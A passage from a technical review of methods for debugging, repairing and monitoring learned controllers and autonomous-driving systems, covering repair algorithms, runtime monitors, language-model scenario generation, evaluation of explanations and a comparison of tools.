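For every controller, at least one of the three rules led to an improvement. But six of the 18 repairs made the controller worse, and no rule was reliable, so an engineer would have to try all three. The engineer could then choose the repair that did best on the original 10,000 runs, because that repair was also the best on the new runs for all six controllers.

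The repair made the first cruise control fail more often. Of the 10,000 recorded runs, 318 failed before the repair and about 2,440 failed after retraining on the barely satisfying patches, so at least 2,100 or so of the new failures were runs that had passed before. The search had found working commands for the failed runs, but a network trained on those commands does not reproduce them exactly, and it may also change its commands in states that were never a problem. The paper suggests that the quality of the retraining is one reason. Choosing barely sufficient commands may also leave no room for error, though it worked best for the second cruise control.

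Like SpectAcle, AutoRepair assumes that the controller caused every violation. The search is also slow. Patching one failed run took about three to eleven minutes on average, whereas simulating one took at most 2.5 seconds.

A car could meet a safety specification by never moving, so the paper also measured how far the car travelled, how well it kept to its speed and how smooth the ride was. It found little loss of performance overall, though the second fuel control became less accurate at keeping the right mixture.

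### Protecting the runs that already pass

Training on failures can easily break runs that used to pass. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) requires that a repair not do this. Its algorithm, ISAR, divides the possible starting states into small regions. It protects the regions where a verifier proves that the controller succeeds from every starting state. It also simulates 100 starting states from each region and targets for repair any region where at least one of them leads to failure.

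ISAR then changes the network's weights at random, a little at a time, and uses a score to decide which changes to keep. For weights $\theta$, sampled states $F$ from the region under repair and sampled states $P$ from the protected regions, the score is

$$e(\theta) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F}\rho(s,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P}\log\rho(s,\theta)$$

The first term rewards greater robustness in the failing region. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected run's margin approaches zero, which discourages changes that bring the run close to failing, and $\lambda$ sets the logarithm's weight. ISAR also rejects any change that makes a sampled protected run fail. The verifier rechecks every region at the end.

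The team compared this with the same search without protection. One test system was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe, and the other was mountain car, the exercise used to test causal repair:

| | Vehicle, unprotected | Vehicle, ISAR | Mountain car, unprotected | Mountain car, ISAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven regions lost | 9 of 141 | 0 of 141 | 29 of 366 | 0 of 366 |
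| Failing regions repaired | 730 of 896 | 730 of 896 | 189 of 523 | 123 of 523 |

Protection reduced the number of repaired regions by about a third on mountain car but did not reduce it on the underwater vehicle. The reduction on mountain car is probably because some starting states require conflicting changes to the same weights.

A region counts as "lost" when the verifier can no longer prove success there, which doesn't necessarily mean the system fails. On the underwater vehicle, the nine lost regions showed no failures in simulation. ISAR's count of zero lost regions leaves out regions that the verifier couldn't prove safe before the repair but where simulations found no failures. ISAR doesn't protect these regions, and mountain car had 11 of them. After ISAR's repair of mountain car, 410 regions contained failures, but only 400 of the original 523 were still unrepaired. The other ten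 must have come from those 11.

Another way to limit the damage is to change the network only where it fails. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide their inputs into cells and give one command per cell. A verifier calculates, step by step, all the states the machine could reach. If these include an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for a different command at that step. Often it is already too late, as when a car is going too fast to stop, so ReachECO goes back one step at a time until it finds a command after which the machine can stay safe. A solver then chooses one command for each cell so that all the corrections are compatible, and the verifier checks the result.

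The repair leaves the commands in all other cells unchanged, but the new command can send the car into different cells later, where an old command may now be wrong. ReachECO therefore runs the verifier again after each repair. When verification succeeds, the proof covers every starting state in the chosen set, whereas causal repair covers one failed run.

ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers it was tested on. It changed the commands in about 13% of the cells when given only the unsafe states, and about 8% when also given the states from which a crash was unavoidable. Repair by ordinary fine-tuning with both kinds of information changed about 97%. Another fine-tuning method, given only the unsafe states, produced no controller that passed every test. In a third experiment, 1,000 simulated drives of a small car revealed no failure, but the verifier could not prove the controller safe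 until ReachECO had changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that these cells may correspond to rare failures or only to the verifier being conservative.

These systems have only a few inputs. The proofs depend on a mathematical model of the machine's motion, and ReachECO, like other methods that tabulate a controller, has trouble with camera images. Engineers can only test a perception network like TaxiNet's for regressions.

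### Restricting the system instead

An engineer may not need to repair the network at all. If TaxiNet can't handle the intersection, the aircraft could hand control back to the pilot before it gets there. A monitor is a program that watches the running system and decides when to do this, and engineers can learn one from the same runs that revealed the failures:

1. Label each simulated run, or each moment in it, by whether a violation follows soon afterwards.
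2. Keep only information that the real machine will have, such as the clock, the weather report and its position. The true distance to the centreline is available in a simulator but not on the runway.
3. Train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the violations. Count a missed failure as much worse than a false alarm.
4. Connect the monitor to a fallback, such as a pilot, a slower speed or a full stop.
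5. Simulate the whole system again with the monitor and the fallback in place.

The last step matters because handing over control changes the run. An alarm half a second before the aircraft leaves the runway is correct but too late to be useful, and an abrupt stop may itself cause an accident.

Suppose that a share $f$ of all runs fail, and that the monitor stops a share $r$ of the failing runs and a share $s$ of the passing ones. The failure rate among the runs it lets through is

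$$\frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r)+(1-f)(1-s)}$$

For the original TaxiNet, $f$ is 0.45. A monitor with $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$ would reduce the failure rate to about 9%, but the pilot would have to take over in more than half of all runs. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would still interrupt about one run in five, and nearly all of those interruptions would be unnecessary.

A monitor can work without a correct explanation. A rule against using TaxiNet on clear afternoons would have prevented many failures even if nobody had identified the shadow as the cause. But the shadow's position in the picture depends on the runway's direction, so the same rule could fail at another airport. A monitor that detected the shadow itself would be more likely to work there.

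A related safeguard, a shield, overrides individual commands that would lead straight to an unsafe state. Kresse and colleagues argue that the override can come too late, because a command many steps earlier may already have made the crash unavoidable. Shields also use computing time for as long as the machine runs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a repair confined to the region around each new obstacle, and includes the shield's total computing time in the comparison.

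An alarm can also start a repair. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a robot whose monitor checks recent performance for signs that the surroundings have changed. If they have, the system retrains the perception network and calculates new controller settings while a duplicate component keeps the robot running. The robot spends less time waiting for engineers, but the new network has to pass its tests without their involvement.

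### Variants of the same failure

To test a repair, engineers need to run the failed scene again, along with others that the unrepaired network fails for the same reason, because a network can pass one scene by learning only that scene. Randomly changing the failed scene may produce one that the unrepaired network passes, or one that it fails for a different reason.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, try to keep the reason fixed while changing everything else. One of their failures is a collision with another road user whose position conflicts with the car's route. When they gave a language model only the scene and the label "collision", it produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. Bug2Scenario works in more steps:

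1. It collects the scene, the type of violation and the part of the trace around it.
2. A language model proposes a cause and says what it is unsure about. The tool turns this into a root-cause pattern, which lists the objects involved, how they interacted, the visible result and what any variant has to keep.
3. The model suggests variants in general terms, such as different weather or a faster pedestrian.
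4. An ordinary program converts each suggestion into coordinates and rejects impossible ones, such as a car placed off the road.
5. The simulator runs the variant, and people compare the video and the trace with the pattern. They label it strictly preserved, partial or boundary, or not preserved.

For the main test, the team chose 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Six language models each produced one variant per failure, giving 180, and another 180 without the root-cause pattern:

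| | With the pattern | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 94 | 87 | – |
| Same mechanism, strictly preserved | 65 | 53 | 0.104 |
| Same mechanism, including partial and boundary cases | 99 | 80 | 0.011 |

The difference under the stricter measure could easily be due to chance. The p-values are probably also too small, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although each failure contributed six of them. For failures that involved a collision, strict preservation was slightly lower with the pattern (11%) than without it (15%). Variants of simpler failures were strictly preserved more often, at 62.5% when the original failure had one type of violation and 5.6% when it had three.

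For nine of the 30 failures, no model produced a strictly preserved variant. The team gave one model the earlier results and let it try again for up to four more rounds. It produced variants for three of the nine, all within the first two rounds.

Cao and colleagues suggest that engineers rerun the variants after a software update to see whether the original problem persists, but they did not test this on a repaired system. Such a test should use only variants that failed before the repair. Only 94 variants recorded a violation, so at least five of the 99 in the broader group recorded none and would pass even if the repair did nothing. The root-cause pattern is also only a hypothesis that a language model formed from a recording. If it is wrong, the variants may share an irrelevant detail and miss the real cause.

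### When a repair confirms the explanation

Engineers often say that a bug was what they thought it was because the fix worked. With a retrained network this is a poor argument, as the shadow on the runway shows. Six tests together would make it a much better one:

1. **The original scenes.** The failed runs now pass, repeatedly if their results vary, and with some margin.
2. **New scenes with the same condition.** If the explanation is low sun, the system does as well in fresh low-sun scenes as in others. None of these scenes may have been in the training data.
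3. **Variants.** Scenes that failed through the same mechanism before the repair now pass, even if they look quite different.
4. **Runs that used to pass.** The engineer reruns the same scenes with the old system and the new one, and counts those that went from pass to fail.
5. **A new search.** The falsifier looks for failures of the repaired system from scratch, and the engineer checks other requirements too, such as reaching the destination on time.
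6. **A control.** A repair of the same size that ignores the explanation does clearly less well on the scenes the explanation describes.

The fourth test has to compare results scene by scene. If passes rise from 830 to 860 in 1,000 scenes, the repair may have fixed 30 scenes and broken none, or fixed 130 and broken 100. The fifth is necessary because the old counterexamples came from a search for the old system's weaknesses. In the car-following case, a planner that assumes a car is still there for a second after losing track of it would fix the original failure, but it might also brake hard for a car that has just turned off the road. A search that varied only the sun and the starting gap would never find this new failure.

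The first five tests show that the repair works, and only the sixth links its success to the explanation. The sixth test won't always be conclusive, because a general improvement may fix all the failures at once. The engineer then has to go back to the unrepaired system, remove the suspected cause from the failing scenes and see whether the failures stop. Replacing a whole component doesn't isolate the cause. The TaxiNet system passed every counterexample when it received the true position, but that result is equally consistent with the shadow, the dim light or the intersection being the cause.

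By this standard, TaxiNet's shadow explanation is well supported because the team switched the shadows off in the original system. The intersection explanation is plausible but less secure. It fits the map and the images, but extra images helped a little in one experiment and did harm in another. Nobody restored the missing markings on the simulated runway to test whether the aircraft would then stay on the line.

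## How accurate are the explanations, and do they help engineers?

Few explanations can be tested as directly as the one about TaxiNet's shadow. For most failures, nobody knows the true cause, so a tool's explanation can't be checked against it. Researchers work around this by planting a fault, using an old bug that developers have already fixed, or changing the supposed cause and rerunning the scene. Each method produces a score, but the scores measure different things.

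### Marking the same answer three ways

Suppose a tool attributes the car-following failure to the detector. If researchers had caused the failure by raising the detector's confidence threshold, the tool would be correct. Now suppose the failure came from a real bug, which the developers fixed by making the planner keep a lost car in memory for one second. A benchmark that assumes the fault is wherever the fix was made would mark the tool wrong, because the fix changes only the planner. The tool would pass a replay test, though, because the car no longer fails when the replay uses the true gap. A tool that attributed the failure to the planner could also pass a replay test, because changing the planner prevents the failure too.

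Researchers can inject as many faults as an experiment needs and know exactly where each one is, but injected faults may be easier to spot than real ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave each tool the correct module, Claude Code ranked the faulty class first more often than HINT on the injected faults. On the nine real bugs, Claude Code did so only once, compared with five times for HINT. The team suggests that injected faults can leave obvious clues at the class level.

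The scoring rule can also be generous. In the tests of CPSDebug, Bartocci and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the explanation included a variable from the faulty block's output. For the failed hydraulic circuits, an engineer would still have to rule out most of the 44 listed variables.

Historical bugs are more realistic but much scarcer. They also lack a single correct location. According to Shaw and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020) found that repairs to driving software changed 104 lines of code on average. Some of those lines may contain the fault, while others may only adapt the surrounding code to the fix, and a benchmark usually provides no way to distinguish them.

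Old bugs may also come with unusually helpful tests. Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, found that tests written by developers make automated repair look better than it is. With tests from users, the repair programs produced fewer correct patches and took longer, presumably because someone who understands a bug can write a test that isolates it. HINT's benchmark has a similar advantage, since every failure in it comes from a fault in the code, while an engineer with a new failure doesn't know whether the code is at fault.

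Historical bugs are of little use for checking explanations of a neural network's errors. Retraining usually changes most of the weights, so engineers can't locate the fault by comparing the old network with the new one. The record might show that they added 5,000 images taken at dusk, but, as with TaxiNet, successful retraining would be weak evidence that low sun had caused the errors.

Replay doesn't require a known fault, so it can test an explanation of a failure whose cause is still unknown. It can show that the outcome depended on the change, at least in the simulator, but not that the changed part was defective. Replay scores can also favour a tool that succeeds on only some of the failures. The necessity score, for example, covers only the repairs that worked. Of the six versions of DeCaF that Ghazal and colleagues tested, random search with a random forest had the highest necessity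 score (0.89) but repaired only 46% of the failing tests.

Changing just one thing is also harder in traffic. Shaw and colleagues describe a problem raised in *Less is More*, a 2022 paper on simplifying test scenes. If an engineer removes a car that never came near the tested one, a car that had been waiting behind it may reach the junction earlier and cause a different encounter. The replay then tests the removal together with its side effects. This problem doesn't arise with LiteRacer's static obstacles, which is one reason results from that simulator may not apply to busy roads.

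In small scenes, researchers can try every combination of obstacles and list all the explanations that fit a definition, as Yaacov and colleagues did to score their rankings. Comparing a program's output with this list shows exactly which of those explanations it found, but an engineer may have wanted a different kind of explanation.

### The January 2026 mapping study

Shaw and colleagues set out to find all the research on debugging driving systems, as opposed to testing them. They searched OpenAlex, a database of more than 250 million scholarly works, for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025. The search combined terms for self-driving cars with terms such as "diagnosis", "causal" and "repair".

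The search returned 6,641 papers, too many to check by hand, so the team screened the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant. All ten of the papers they had started from were in the top 1,300, which suggested that the cut-off was safe. Two members of the team screened the titles separately and kept 117 papers, then checked the abstracts and full texts. All four members settled the disagreements, which left fourteen papers. The team found one more search term, "root cause", in the reference lists of those papers, and a second round with it added a fifteenth paper.

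Two of the 15 are studies of past bugs and propose no method. The other 13 divide as follows, with some papers in several rows:

| Task | Papers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | 4 | Cut a failing scene or recording down to the vehicles or moments that matter |
| Localisation | 10 | Find the module, message, parameter or code responsible |
| Explanation | 3 | Describe how the failure came about |
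| Repair | 3 | Change parameters, functions or the rules that decide which function takes priority |

The count of ten is approximate because two of the descriptions in the section on localisation seem to belong to other papers on the list. The team added simplification to the usual three tasks, and it largely overlaps with sufficient explanations.

Of the three explanation papers, only ACAV automatically explains failures of a whole driving system. It picks out the important events in an accident recording. One of the other papers is a manual investigation of a crash by an autonomous race car, and the other explains the decisions of a single learned lane-change model.

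The work on individual modules covers path planner parameters, faulty camera data, and interference between control functions such as lane keeping. Several other methods search across modules for the source of an error. Shaw and colleagues left out end-to-end systems because they considered debugging them much like debugging any neural network, and they treated general methods for repairing networks as a separate field. They therefore say little about what to do when the learned component is at fault.

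Fifteen is probably an undercount. The list includes ROCAS but not DiaVio, the 2024 tool that classifies simulated crashes, although DiaVio's subject seems to fit. DiaVio may have ranked below the top 2,000, or the reviewers may have rejected it. Most tools for Simulink models fall outside the study because they are not specific to driving.

The team also looked for software that an engineer could use. Five of the ten entries in their list are simulation environments: CARLA, LGSVL, PreScan, AutoDRIVE and Apollo, although Apollo is mainly a driving system. Three more are general-purpose products: Simulink, a machine-learning library, and SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. The other two are AdRep, which repairs the weights of neural networks, and ACAV. The address printed for ACAV has "username" in place of the account name, so it looks like a placeholder.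 Zheng and colleagues later compared HINT with ACAV, so they must have obtained the program or rebuilt it.

Shaw and colleagues report that most of the 15 papers describe a framework without sharing an implementation. Six used real vehicles or real data, and seven stayed in simulation or the laboratory. None of the 15 is an experience report, in which engineers describe how a method worked in practice.

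### Do ranked lists help programmers?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from ordinary software. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso pointed out that most tests of debugging tools assume "perfect bug understanding", meaning that a programmer reading down the tool's list will recognise the fault and know how to fix it as soon as they reach the faulty statement. If that were true, moving the faulty statement from tenth place to second would always save time.

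Parnin and Orso compared how well programmers debugged with an ordinary debugger and with a tool that ranked program statements using the Tarantula formula. Later researchers applied the same formula to neurons and Simulink blocks. The participants were 34 graduate students, some with a year or more of industry experience. Each had two faults to find and fix, with a description of each failure and a way to reproduce it. One fault made square pieces rotate abnormally in a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines of code. The other was in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text files, a less familiar subject for most programmers.

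The tool helped the more experienced students find the fault faster on the easy task but gave them no benefit on the harder one, although the researchers had expected it to be more useful on harder tasks. Most of the students also ignored the order of the list and searched it for statements that fitted a hunch about the fault, so a better ranking would have helped them less than its accuracy score suggests.

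The study had only two tasks and 34 students, and Parnin and Orso call it preliminary. It was still large for the field. They found only a handful of earlier experiments, with fewer than 100 participants in total, and most of the programs had under 100 lines. The results often depended on program size. In one experiment, six students debugged programs of about 400 lines, and the three who had a slicing tool did no better than the others. With programs of 25 to 52 lines, the tool saved time on some of the faults.

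The most encouraging result came from Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer click on something in a program's window and ask, for instance, why a rectangle is blue. Whyline shows the program statements responsible, and the programmer can then ask about those. In a study where 20 people worked on two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, those who used Whyline finished twice as fast as those with only a traditional debugger.

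An engineer investigating a crash has the kind of question Whyline answers, such as why the car didn't brake at 1 s. HINT's written hypotheses and CPSDebug's snapshots are closer to an answer than a ranked list of neurons is. But a programmer can check Whyline's answer by reading a few statements, while checking an explanation of a crash may require a new simulation. Whyline's success is a reason to test this kind of explanation with engineers, but it doesn't show that the existing ones work.

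### What engineers have said about the tools

There is little evidence from engineers who work with cyber-physical systems. Bartocci and colleagues sent some of CPSDebug's results to three such engineers: one at a car manufacturer with over 300,000 employees, one at a large maker of simulation software, and one at a small company that builds testing tools. One found the tool potentially very useful and two found it somewhat useful. All three said they would experiment with it.

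The engineers also received an explanation of the fault, so they already knew the answer when they judged the output. Even so, two of them could not clearly see from the output how the cause had led to the effect. This is worrying in a tool meant to explain failures, and more informative than the general approval. One engineer wanted to see the recorded values of each suspicious signal, and two asked for better highlighting. The engineer from the car manufacturer warned that production models contain many block types that the tool did not support.

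The two engineers who reviewed the hypotheses about Volvo's mining trucks also knew the answers. Ghazal and colleagues reviewed DeCaF's explanations themselves and found all of them meaningful, which is weak evidence that someone who hadn't built the tool would agree. The study of specification mistakes tested only whether people could write formulas. None of these studies measured whether an engineer who didn't know the fault would find it sooner with a tool's help.

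Accuracy can't stand in for that measurement. Suppose a share $a$ of a tool's explanations are right, a right one saves the engineer $s$ hours, and a wrong one costs $c$ hours. The average saving is

$$a s - (1-a)\,c$$

and the tool is worth using only if $a > c/(s+c)$. If a right explanation saves two hours and a wrong one wastes three, the tool has to be right more than 60% of the time. If the engineer can test an explanation with a ten-minute simulation, a wrong one costs far less, and even a tool that is usually wrong may be worth running.

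Benchmarks estimate $a$. To estimate $s$ and $c$, a study would have to give engineers unfamiliar failures, withhold the tool from half the engineers, and include some wrong explanations to measure how long people believed them. Ideally, some of the failures would come from a neural network, which engineers can't read the way the students in Parnin and Orso's study could read the faulty code.

### Choosing a tool

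Which tools an engineer can use depends mostly on how much of the system they can see and how many times they can run the simulator. In the table, "black box" means that a tool needs only a scene or an input signal and the result of running it. The simulation figures come from the published tests. A dash in the last column means that the code's availability is unconfirmed.

| Tool | Access | Input | Output | Simulation runs | Tested with a learned component? | Public code? |
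|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation monitor | Signals in the specification | A trace and an STL formula | The moments that caused the violation | None | No | – |
| VerifAI | Black box | Ranges of scenes and a requirement | Tables of failing and passing scenes | Hundreds to thousands | Yes | Yes |
| SEDE | Inside of the network | Misread images and a simulator | Rules for each group of failures | 100–200 hours of searching with a detailed simulator | Yes, on single images | – |
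| Necessary explanations | Black box | One failed scene | A minimal set of obstacles | Up to about 2,300 | Yes | – |
| DeCaF | Black box | Failing input signals and a requirement | Altered signals that pass, and conditions on them | Up to 15,000 per requirement, plus replays | Only by Yaacov and colleagues | – |
| Component substitution | Signals into and out of one component | One failed scene | Whether the failure depended on that component | One per substitution | Yes | No special tool needed |
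| Causal repair | Controller's inputs and outputs | One failed scene | Changed commands that pass | About 900–1,200, plus a random search | Yes | – |
| Tactical | Neuron outputs | Failing and passing runs | Ranked neurons | One set of tests | Yes | – |
| CPSDebug | Internal signals of a Simulink model | Passing runs and a failing one | Suspicious signals and blocks, in order of time | 100–151 | No | – |
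| ROCAS | Module messages and settings | An accident recording | The object, module and parameter involved | Two searches, each with many runs | Yes, but it changes only parameters | – |
| HINT | Recording, design documents and source code | One failed run | Ranked classes and functions | None | Yes, but with no perception faults | Prompts, templates and test scripts |

The figure for DeCaF comes from its first step, in which Ghazal and colleagues ran 30 or 50 searches per requirement, each with up to 300 iterations. The results apply to every failure of that requirement, and Yaacov and colleagues got useful answers from 100 to 400 runs. Still, at one minute per simulation, 15,000 simulations take more than ten days on a single machine, and the hardest search for a necessary explanation takes about a day and a half. An engineer with a slow simulator should first consider the methods in the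 rows with few runs.

For a system with a separate detector, a sensible first step is substitution, which means running the simulation with true values in place of the system's own. A handful of runs can show whether the engineer should turn next to the perception tools or to the rest of the software. Zheng and colleagues mention two research tools, ADSDx and RVPLAYER, that work this way through repeated simulation.

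If the detector is at fault and has misread many images, SEDE can describe what those images have in common, provided the team can inspect the network's internals and the simulator can render the relevant details. If a small learned controller seems to be at fault, causal repair is suitable when the controller has only two or three numeric inputs, and Tactical can handle more.

For conventional software, the choice of method depends on what the engineer has. CPSDebug needs a Simulink model and plenty of passing runs. ROCAS suits a modular car when the accident can be replayed and the engineer suspects the car's settings. HINT is better when a rerun is impossible or too expensive, but it depends on good design documents. An engineer who has only a trace and a formula can use a causation monitor, or measure the violation with RTAMT, whose code is public.

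When a supplier doesn't disclose how a system works internally, engineers can still use VerifAI to collect failures, necessary explanations to identify the obstacles behind a particular failure, and DeCaF to identify the input signals behind it. They could then send the supplier a small scene that reliably reproduces the crash, which is often the most useful kind of bug report.

The developers of an end-to-end driving network are in almost the same position. They can see every weight, but the tools in the table that examine a network's internals work on single images or small controllers. To explain a crash by a large driving network, they would also have to start with the black-box methods in the table.
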